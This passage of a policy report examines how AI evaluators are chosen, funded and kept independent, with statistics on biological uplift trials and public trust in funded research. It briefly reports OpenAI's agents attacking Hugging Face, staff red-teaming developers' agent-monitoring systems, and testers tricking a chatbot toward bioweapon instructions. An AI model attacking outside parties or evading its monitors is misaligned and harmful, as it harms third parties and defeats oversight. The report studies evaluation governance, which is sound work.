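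METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the proposed standard for editorial control, but doesn't fully meet it because Anthropic has the right to redact evidence. Apollo's terms protect unfavourable conclusions reasonably well but let OpenAI influence the supporting evidence. SecureBio's terms with Anthropic clearly fail the standard because the company can stop publication altogether.

### Social ties, small teams and revocable access

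Rules on shares and jobs don't cover friendships, but social ties are one of Gyges's reasons for doubting METR's independence from Anthropic. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked together or may want to later. The same is true of biological uplift research, where a few researchers appear on several of the main studies. An evaluator may find it unpleasant to publicly accuse a former colleague of carelessness, even if no money is involved.

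Embedding is likely to strengthen these ties, because evaluators share an office with the people whose work they judge. But embedding is useful partly because of this closeness, since employees are more likely to confide in someone they know. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners and that the staff rotate. With rotation, AI evaluations would lose some of the knowledge evaluators had built up about the company, but evaluators would have less time to grow close to its employees.

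Krell objects mainly to the size of METR's team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. If five documents among a company's records reveal a problem, evaluators who read a random tenth of the records will miss all five about 59% of the time, and those who read 30% will miss them all about 17% of the time. Good evaluators who can choose where to look should do better than they would by reading at random, but they may do much worse if the company chooses the documents.

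A small team of two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

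Small teams can find problems when the question is narrow. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A biology evaluator could also find flaws in a filter within weeks. But six people couldn't run an uplift trial on the scale of Active Site's and also review everything else, so a small embedded team is better suited to checking a developer's trial than to running its own.

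The fear that developers will withdraw access is harder to assess, because an evaluator who softens a finding to keep access leaves no public trace. METR published a clear criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and received far more access in October, which is good evidence that one unfavourable review didn't end the relationship. The evidence is weaker for biology, where a finding of serious uplift could delay a release or force a company to restrict its best model. Either outcome would harm the company much more than a complaint about a survey.

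Working with several developers at once also gives an evaluator some protection. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but had no editorial control. A company that pulled out would draw attention to itself, and METR could still report on the other three. No comparable joint report exists for biological uplift, although SecureBio already tests models from more than one developer and could write one if those developers agreed.

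Resident bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of private AI auditors therefore want governments to regulate the companies directly. Until a law gives evaluators similar rights, a contract could provide part of the protection. It could guarantee access for a fixed period that covers several model releases. If the developer ended the arrangement early, the contract could also allow evaluators to publish their findings and the developer's stated reason for ending it.

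## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while METR does similar work there without pay. Anthropic chose both. A pooled fund, a regulator or a government laboratory could choose the evaluators instead. Legislators in California and in Congress have started to write rules for outside evaluators. Each arrangement leaves some conflict of interest, because any other payer also has interests and the developer usually still decides who gets access to the model.

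### Payment by the developer

Under direct payment, the developer picks an evaluator, agrees on the work and pays for it. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price, at least until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying. It refuses payment that depends on the results and takes no separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps any employee with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation.

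Apollo's rules limit the money at stake, but an evaluator can still hope for a repeat contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for each test, and rehires the evaluator 90% of the time after a reassuring report but 60% after an alarming one. An alarming report then reduces the evaluator's expected income from the next contract alone by $150,000, even though the fee for the current contract did not depend on the result.

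Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic as well as its testing contract. It also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Apollo's ban on grants and investments wouldn't necessarily cover a partnership like this. A stricter rule would count all income an evaluator and its parent company get from the developer.

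Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. Anthropic's independence rule, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* summarises it, would exclude Accenture if it barred all funding from Anthropic. If the rule bars only financial dependence, Anthropic needs to specify how much income an evaluator may receive from it.

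Businesses that use AI could also pay for tests. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and had grown from eight employees to about 30 that year, according to CNBC. But a bank has much more reason to pay for a test of which model handles its paperwork best than for a study of whether that model could help someone grow a virus, so customers are unlikely to finance uplift research.

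### Evaluators that live on donations

An evaluator can raise millions of dollars without developers' money, as METR has done. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to support large projects, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Contributions to METR in all of 2024 totaled $13.6 million, so it must have received or recorded part of the award later.

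METR has since grown much richer. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Some of that money may arrive over several years, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 total. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and can clearly afford to turn down a contract with bad terms, which is harder for an evaluator that depends on fees.

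METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Because it has so many sources of money, METR could probably survive losing any one of the smaller ones.

METR's rules on gifts from developers' employees also seem to have tightened. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes described a policy of accepting donations from individual employees, but not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. The change matters because employees often own shares in their company and would lose money if an evaluator reported a serious danger, and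 the earlier policy let them provide almost half of METR's funding.

An evaluator funded by donations still has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It could remove part of this incentive by paying the normal price for publicly available models, which its new income should make easier. But it would still need a developer's agreement to use an unreleased model.

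Donor funding also cannot get an evaluator more time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test the first Astra model before its release, but SecureBio received four. It had already narrowed its assessment to fit the schedule. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

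Donor-funded groups may also depend heavily on a single donor. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, on top of $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller grants, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. It is also a major donor to SecureBio, whose tests a reader might check against Epoch's criticism of biological risk tests. Agreement between the two groups would be less reassuring than agreement between groups with unrelated donors, though nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving influenced either of them.

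Donors who worry about AI risk may also prefer to support groups that find it. A donor-funded evaluator could have the opposite problem from Apollo, because an alarming report would make its next grant more likely. This makes the two kinds of evaluator useful checks on each other.

### Pooled funds and levies

In a pooled fund, several developers contribute and someone else chooses which researchers get the money. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the main example so far. It takes money from philanthropists as well as companies, and at first the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it independently, according to Koivula and Tlaie.

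A pooled fund makes it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator. If five companies have equal votes on grants and one wants to cut off an evaluator over an alarming report, it needs two others to agree. That agreement may be hard to get, since bad news about one model can help its competitors. But the companies also share some interests. A finding that all frontier models give novices serious uplift could bring costly rules for every member, so a fund that answered to its contributors would have reason not to look for evidence of it.

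Koivula and Tlaie want to expand the AI Safety Fund so that it pays for assessments of particular models. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods and rotate those who work with only one company. Outside management would ease antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors pool their money.

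The fund could still depend on one or two companies, because contributions would rise with each company's capital spending on AI. If five companies paid $50 million, $50 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million, the two largest contributors would supply 71% of the money. The risk of losing either one could influence the fund's managers, even if neither company had a vote. A reserve large enough to cover a year or two of grants would make that risk less serious.

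The fund's rule for rehiring evaluators may matter as much as who contributes to the fund. In the earlier example of 100 honest research groups, a developer that favoured reassuring ones cut the detection rate from 40% to 29%. A fund could instead occasionally give the groups a model it already knew to be dangerous, without telling them so, then rehire every group that detected the danger and half of those that missed it. After five rounds, demanding groups would make up 81% of the pool, and the detection rate would rise from 40% to 52%.

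A fund would still have few evaluators to choose from. Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom. Koivula and Tlaie say that some of these organisations' staff will have come from AI companies and may hold shares that they can't sell for years. Excluding all of these people could leave too few who know how to do the work. A fund could instead bar them only from testing their former employer's models, though they might then have a reason to be harsh on its competitors.

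Changing who pays also wouldn't protect a developer's employees who help evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes his account. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Developers' employees would need access to the channel too.

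Companies could refuse to join a voluntary fund, or leave it after an unwelcome report. A levy would make payment compulsory. A legislature would set the rate, and a public body would collect the money and either choose the evaluators or appoint a board to choose them. The Health Effects Institute, which combines public and industry money, is a partial precedent.

The public body would have interests of its own. Its managers might exaggerate the danger to justify a higher levy. If the levy were a fixed share of capital spending, the body would also lose income whenever its findings slowed the industry. Legislators could avoid the second problem by setting the body's budget several years in advance and adjusting the levy rate to raise that amount.

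Insurers could also push developers toward good tests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to cover developers that commission credible outside assessments. An insurer wants an accurate assessment because it loses money if it underestimates the risk and customers if it overestimates it. But this only works if the law makes developers liable for the harm their models cause. A serious biological attack could also cost far more than any insurer could pay, so insurers would have little reason to study the worst cases carefully.

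### Government laboratories

When a government tests models itself, taxpayers provide the money and officials choose the questions. Britain created the first state-backed organisation to do this, now called the AI Security Institute, "for the public interest", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a biological weapon. In the News Times version of the article, Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

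The institute doesn't need developers' money, but it needs access to their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later. This shows that a government laboratory can test a model quickly, but Anthropic could decide which governments received the model. Every other country had to rely on Anthropic, the Americans or the British to assess it.

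Many of the institute's staff used to work at OpenAI and Google. They bring skills that the civil service would struggle to find elsewhere, but some may hope to return to industry, where pay is much higher.

A government can study questions that no developer would pay to answer. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to begin with the biological outcomes that matter most, identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then design tests. A developer that begins with the tests it already has may measure less important risks. The agency can follow this advice only if it has the budget, and elected officials could cut that budget if they disliked the findings.

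The European AI Office must enforce the safety rules for general-purpose models but lacks the capacity to do so, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Nonprofits have filled part of the gap with charitable money. A proposed $500,000 grant to FAR.AI would partly fund tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI is developing for a group that works with the office. Private donors can therefore influence which risks a public regulator can measure.

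### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab that Britain announced in October 2026 won't study uplift, so it can't show how well uplift studies would work under mixed funding. But it is a useful test of what a government gets from developers and what it owes them in return.

OpenAI has promised £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, on top of £100 million from the government, according to the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Google DeepMind will contribute its scientists' time and hopes to provide access to its models. The developers' contributions listed in the announcement are credits and other help in kind, not cash.

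Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, because it can't use them to pay biologists or rent laboratories, and presumably can't spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model. The credits may also cost the developer much less than their face value. If OpenAI spends 30p to provide £1 of service, its £100 million contribution costs it £30 million. Both companies also gain a prominent customer whose scientists will get used to working with their models.

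The lab will be an independent nonprofit outside government departments, with a scientific advisory committee of people from universities, industry and charities. The government has promised to say more about the committee later, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of the lab's remit and operations have yet to emerge. The most important missing detail is whether companies that provide credits will have any say over the lab's research or publications. Industry seats on the committee are reasonable if it only advises on science, but would be harder to defend if it also chose projects.

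The public money lets the lab's managers act with a good deal of independence if they choose to. £100 million would pay for about 70 trials the size of Active Site's. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, the lab would lose two-thirds of its announced resources, including access to their best models, but could still pay its staff.

One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times, but in its announcement the government refers more broadly to resilience to biological risks, including those that AI makes possible. The lab's early work uses the donated models to study outbreaks and treatments and doesn't study the models themselves, so the conflict is mild. It would become serious if the lab's scientists noticed that a donor's model gave dangerous help and had to decide whether to publish.

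The government could keep the two roles apart by leaving model testing to the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package. The lab could then pass worrying observations to the institute, whose budget doesn't depend on credits from the companies.

Early praise came from people involved in the project. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a major new global institution". Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, applauded the government's foresight. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, points out that Clifford used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Reid also says Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI. That will be harder if the public sees officials and developers' executives moving between the same few jobs.

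### What the law requires

Legislators can regulate outside evaluation without changing who pays the evaluators. They can require developers to use an outside evaluator, license the organisations that qualify, or make developers publish the test results.

The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the code of practice under the act does require independent assessments in some situations. Both accounts can be right, because signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs appoints the evaluator itself, and it can go without one if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if its own early search finds nobody qualified.

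The exception for developers that look for an evaluator and fail to find one is understandable when the field is so small. But it also gives a developer a reason not to look very hard, or to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse. A public list of qualified evaluators, with the terms each had turned down, would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it couldn't find one.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations, according to CNBC.

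The idea comes from Fathom, which proposed a marketplace of such organisations in June 2025. The government would license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In an ordinary marketplace, the developer would choose and pay one of the licensed organisations, so the conflict of interest created by direct payment would remain. Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, accepts that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He looks to government oversight to prevent this, since an evaluator that could lose its licence has a reason to be careful.

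How well that works depends on how often the government checks. If officials re-examine a random 10% of assessments, an evaluator that softens one report has a 90% chance of avoiding re-examination, and one that softens five has a 59% chance that none of them is re-examined. Even when officials do check a report, they may not be able to prove it was too soft, especially if experts disagree about the biological risk. The government would do better to check more of the high-stakes assessments and fewer of the routine ones.

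A registry lets the public see who works as an auditor, and a state could use it to publish auditors' financial interests, but registration alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor listed. Reporting duties, such as those in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, give outsiders more information to criticise, but they don't by themselves change who hires or pays the evaluator.

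The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring verification organisations into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and Fathom helped draft some of its language. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that he had met one of the sponsors to express support for that part of the bill.

Both leading developers backed the California bills. Anthropic supported them in August, before Governor Newsom had decided whether to sign them. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day he signed them, too late to influence the legislature. Lehane said the company would prefer a federal requirement but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. Developers might welcome these laws because an official licence would make their evaluators' reports more convincing to customers and courts. That could benefit everyone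 if the licences are hard to get, but it would also make a weak licensing system more harmful than having none.

### The White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits developers to much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document, promising to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

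The accord doesn't specify how companies should fund evaluators, how much access to give them or to whom they should report, according to CNBC. A developer could therefore keep its promise by choosing an evaluator, paying it and receiving the report in private. It could also hire a firm that earns far more from selling the developer's products than from testing them. METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic meets a much higher standard, but the accord doesn't favour that arrangement over the weaker ones.

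Under a licensing law, a government can at least reject an evaluator that a developer has chosen, but nobody has this power under the accord. The accord may still have some effect, because a company that signed in public and then hired no evaluator would have to explain why to journalists and legislators. That pressure is weakest on details such as the length of a test or the size of a trial, which get little press coverage and can decide the result.

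### One uplift study under each arrangement

Suppose a developer is about to release the model from the earlier example. The model doubles novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 10% to 20%, but nobody knows this yet. A trial with 100 people would cost about $1.2 million and miss the effect 71% of the time, while one with 600 people would cost about $7.5 million and miss it 7% of the time.

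| Source of money | Who picks the researchers | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Researchers want the next contract |
| Donors | The research group, with its donors | Donors may prefer alarming results |
| Pooled fund | Fund managers | Contributors all benefit from reassurance |
| Levy | Public body | Its budget may depend on the industry or on alarm |
| Government laboratory | Officials | Ministers want investment, and staff may want jobs in industry |

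If the developer pays, it can save more than $6 million by choosing the smaller trial. A finance department that approves the cheaper proposal just to save money also gives the company a good chance of a reassuring headline, even if managers know nothing about statistical power and the researchers do everything else honestly.

A donor-funded group could choose the larger trial if it had enough money. The trial would take more than half of a year's contributions for a group with METR's 2024 income, or about a tenth of the total for a group with $71 million in commitments. The group would also have to persuade the developer to supply the model without its filters. If the developer refused, the group could test the filtered version after its public release, but that would not measure what the model can do without filters.

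One company's contribution to a pooled fund could pay for the larger trial, even at the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range of $10 million to $50 million. The contributors would have more influence over the standard for reassurance. Suppose the fund's managers first plan to call a model reassuring only if the trial excludes a doubling of the success rate. The 600-person trial would wrongly pass a model that does double the rate about 2.5% of the time. If the contributors persuade the managers to accept a trial that excludes only a tripling, about 235 people would be enough, at a cost of $2.9 million, but that trial would pass the same model about 23% of the time. Because the change would look like a sensible way to save money, the fund should decide what increase a trial must exclude before anyone knows which model it will test, and publish its reasons.

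A public body funded by a levy could set the limit through open consultation. Companies could argue for a tripling, and biologists and patients' groups could respond publicly. But hiring researchers through a public competition could take months, and the trial itself already takes too long to finish before a release. The body could shorten the delay by keeping a research team and a laboratory on contract and running a trial whenever a new generation of models appeared.

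The AI Security Institute could run the 600-person trial with its own staff for less than 5% of its additional £120 million. But its officials might hesitate to publish an alarming result in the week a minister announced an investment by the developer whose model was tested. Setting the publication date when the trial begins would make such a delay visible.

The developer could block the unfiltered version of the trial unless it had commissioned the work itself. A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to supply the model for any trial that a licensed evaluator or public laboratory registers, no matter who pays for it.

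## How the public and policymakers receive developer-funded findings

The results of an uplift trial can inform regulation and public opinion only if people believe them. Surveys suggest that Americans would rather have independent experts than developers test AI, and most say they trust research less when industry funds it. Experiments confirm that the public thinks less of a study when a company is involved, though doctors react less consistently. But accounts of the Active Site trial did not mention who paid for it or how large an effect it could have missed when they reported that models gave no significant uplift.

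### Whom people want to test AI

In 2025 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of Americans who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before their release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The figures total 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.

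Only 16% of Americans said each company should be allowed to write its own safety rules, but 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, about as many as wanted the government to write them (54%).

The Gallup question doesn't show who people think should pay the experts. Most respondents would probably count Active Site's researchers as independent experts, although the developers' industry body paid for part of their trial. Brundage and colleagues cite polling with the same pattern in their case for outside auditors. That polling supports having outsiders do the work, but it can't settle the dispute over whether to fund them through direct payment, pooled funds or levies.

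Verasight's June 2026 survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, found even broader support for outside review, with 89% of US adults supporting independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing". That question mentioned no cost or delay, which makes it easy to agree with. Still, the answers suggest that people want to see developers' own results as well as independent ones.

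The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies ranked fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it has a stake in this result, but Gallup's survey is consistent with it.

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it had risen significantly in a year while trust in it stayed low. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

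Public suspicion of sponsored research goes well beyond AI. In an older survey by the Pew Research Center, 58% of Americans said they trusted findings less if an industry group had funded the research, 32% said it made no difference and 10% trusted them more. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a 2023 survey in which 84% were confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their field. But 70% said scientists would not publish a finding that ran counter to the interests of the organisation running the study. Most people therefore seem to trust scientists' competence but worry, like critics of developers' publication rights, that unwelcome findings will be withheld.

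### How disclosed funding changes belief

Surveys record what people say about funding in general. To test whether the funding source changes how people judge a particular study, researchers show them the same study attributed to different funders.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. Each doctor read three summaries, one of a trial with high methodological rigour, one with medium and one with low. Each summary named either no funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest.

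Doctors were less likely to rate a trial as highly rigorous when its summary named a company as the funder than when it named no funder (odds ratio 0.63). They were also less confident in the results (0.71) and less willing to prescribe the drug (0.68). If half of the doctors would have been willing to prescribe a drug with no funder named, an odds ratio of 0.68 would reduce that to about 40%. The gap was larger when company funding was compared with NIH funding, according to Science-Based Medicine.

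Two later experiments with doctors found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used 75 real trials and 354 French general practitioners. Naming the funder and the authors' financial ties lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, but the interval ran from a drop of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The team designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so its null result, like Active Site's, does not rule out a moderate one.

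Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a fictitious trial of an antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results. The psychiatrists believed that funding matters but didn't apply this belief to the trial they were judging, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions based on polls like Pew's.

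Researchers may be more responsive to conflicts of interest. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of the US public. A conflict of interest reduced their trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average, though the effect varied considerably with the type of conflict. The team counted professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones, so charities and biosecurity groups that warn about AI can't assume readers will see them as neutral.

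### Whether neutral partners and safeguards restore trust

Developers often share the cost of a study with a charity or work with a university or government laboratory. An experiment about food suggests that such partnerships increase public trust only a little. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley, McCright and colleagues asked 526 American adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats harm health. Each person read about one of 15 partnerships between Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group. Participants then rated how fairly the partners would behave, including whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

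| Other partners | Without Kellogg's | With Kellogg's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.64 |
| Purdue | 5.17 | 4.23 |
| CDC | 4.91 | 4.17 |
| UCS | 5.42 | 4.18 |
| Purdue and CDC | 4.86 | 4.23 |
| Purdue and UCS | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| CDC and UCS | 5.44 | 4.26 |
| All three | 5.29 | 4.56 |

Each average in the table comes from only 26 to 44 people, so small differences mean little. But every partnership scored lower with Kellogg's than without it, by 0.92 points on average. In a second experiment, with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, including the company lowered ratings by 0.73 points. Including the advocacy group raised ratings by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, while the university and the government agency made no clear difference to perceived fairness. People who rated a partnership as less fair were also less willing to act on its results or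 say the government should pay attention to them.

Safeguards made up for only part of the perceived fairness lost when a company took part. In a follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019) told some people that the trans fats partnership would keep its funders at arm's length, have an independent advisory board or publish all its data. Among 1,263 people, the arm's-length promise raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points and the board raised it by 0.28. Open data raised it by 0.17, which could have been due to chance. Kellogg's presence lowered it by between 0.96 and 1.27 points. In a second experiment, with 1,076 people, partnerships with two or three safeguards did no better than partnerships with one.

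The Active Site trial had some version of all three safeguards, since its funders had no authority over the design, an advisory board reviewed the work and the team published its analysis code. If people reacted to AI developers as they did to Kellogg's, describing these safeguards would probably restore less than half of the lost trust. They are still worth having because they reduce actual bias, whether or not the public gives the researchers credit for them.

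People may care more about what a company-linked group concludes than about how it operates. Árvai and colleagues (2020), in *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards*, found that people perceived such boards as legitimate only when the boards recommended stricter policies on risk. Readers should treat a developer's own findings in roughly the same way, since an alarming report goes against the developer's interest. But a developer with a sound, reassuring study would then struggle to persuade the public of it.

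None of these experiments involved an AI company, and the ones about food used brief descriptions of hypothetical research. People might trust research funded by an AI developer more or less than research funded by a cereal maker. Researchers could find out cheaply by describing the same uplift study to several thousand people and randomly varying the result and the funder (a developer, a pooled fund, a charity or a government).

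### Whether distrust tracks the quality of the work

Distrust of a funder helps readers only if it leads them to doubt the studies that deserve it. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous ones. But Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they discounted industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trials were rigorous or weak.

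Kesselheim and colleagues thought this went too far, because a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods and excessive doubt could keep good results from patients. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on NEJM's blog, took the doctors' side. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine, pointed out that selective reporting can bias even the best-designed study, and concluded that the doctors were about right or slightly too sceptical. The Cochrane review partly supports him, since the usual measures of quality didn't explain why sponsored trials had better results.

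Discounting all developer-funded findings equally gives developers the wrong incentive. If the public would doubt a large trial as much as a small one, a developer gains no credibility by paying millions of dollars more for the large one.

Trusting an uplift study less because a developer funded it also doesn't correct the most likely mistake in reading one, which is to treat a null result from a small trial as evidence of safety. A 100-person trial funded by a charity or government would be just as likely to miss a doubling of success rates as one funded by a developer, but more people would believe the result and be wrongly reassured. Changing the funder without increasing the sample could therefore leave the public worse informed.

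Habits from medicine could make this worse. The Dutch psychiatrists found the trial more credible when the new drug did no better than the old one, rating it 5.10 versus 4.29 for a positive result. That makes sense for drugs, but a reader who applied the same rule to uplift studies would put more trust in the null results that developers usually prefer.

Most people can't check a study's statistical power, so they look for simpler signs of quality. In a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 Americans, described in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said scientists' openness about their data and methods mattered to them in deciding whether to believe a finding. Disclosure of funders mattered to 63% and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. Uplift researchers are poorly placed to offer openness and peer review. They may have to withhold details that could help an attacker, and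 the reports by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues first appeared as preprints, before peer review. The independent statement that the STREAM standard recommends in such cases could partly make up for this.

### How others described the Active Site trial

The article in Hindustan Times reported that "AI models provided no significant uplift" and gave the number of people in each group who had completed the core tasks. It mentioned neither the trial's funders nor its low statistical power. Readers could see that the numbers were small, but the article didn't explain that the result was compatible with models more than doubling people's chances of completing the tasks.

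Two of the trial's authors drew different lessons in that article. Joe Torres said the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti said nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices had made a virus at all. Both points are fair, but Righetti's isn't about uplift, since novices without models made the harmless virus too. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought people with advanced biology degrees might gain more from models than novices do. The trial doesn't show whether she is right because it didn't include anyone with such a degree.

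The newspaper's article as a whole was not reassuring, even though the null result suited developers. It described the result as a sign that models "still have some way to go" in the laboratory, then argued that developers might need to release new models more slowly.

*From Protocol to Pipette*, a University of Virginia blog post from March 2026, compared the trial with the Scale AI and SecureBio study and concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones. That is a reasonable reading of the two studies together. The post called the estimated 1.4-fold gain "statistically uncertain", a caveat that Hindustan Times left out, but it didn't name the trial's funders or explain that the main comparison had little statistical power. It also suggested that the laboratory barriers might largely disappear if a novice used AI to design an experiment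 and had a commercial laboratory carry it out.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that nearly 90% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting dangerous information. The post changed this to "no difficulty", which made an alarming claim stronger. Claims can therefore become exaggerated as people repeat them, even when no developer is involved.

Journalists don't always say who pays outside evaluators either. The Irish Times report on AI and bioweapons described SecureBio and Red Queen Bio as specialists that often work with AI companies on risk tests, but did not say who funds that work. These accounts show that a team can disclose its funders in a paper without the information reaching readers of the coverage, though they are too few to show how most people heard about biological uplift.

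A journalist could cover both omissions in two sentences, such as "People with AI models did no better, but the trial was too small to rule out that models more than double the chance of success. The AI companies' industry body paid for part of it." If there were room for only one, the first would be more useful.

### How experts and forecasters responded

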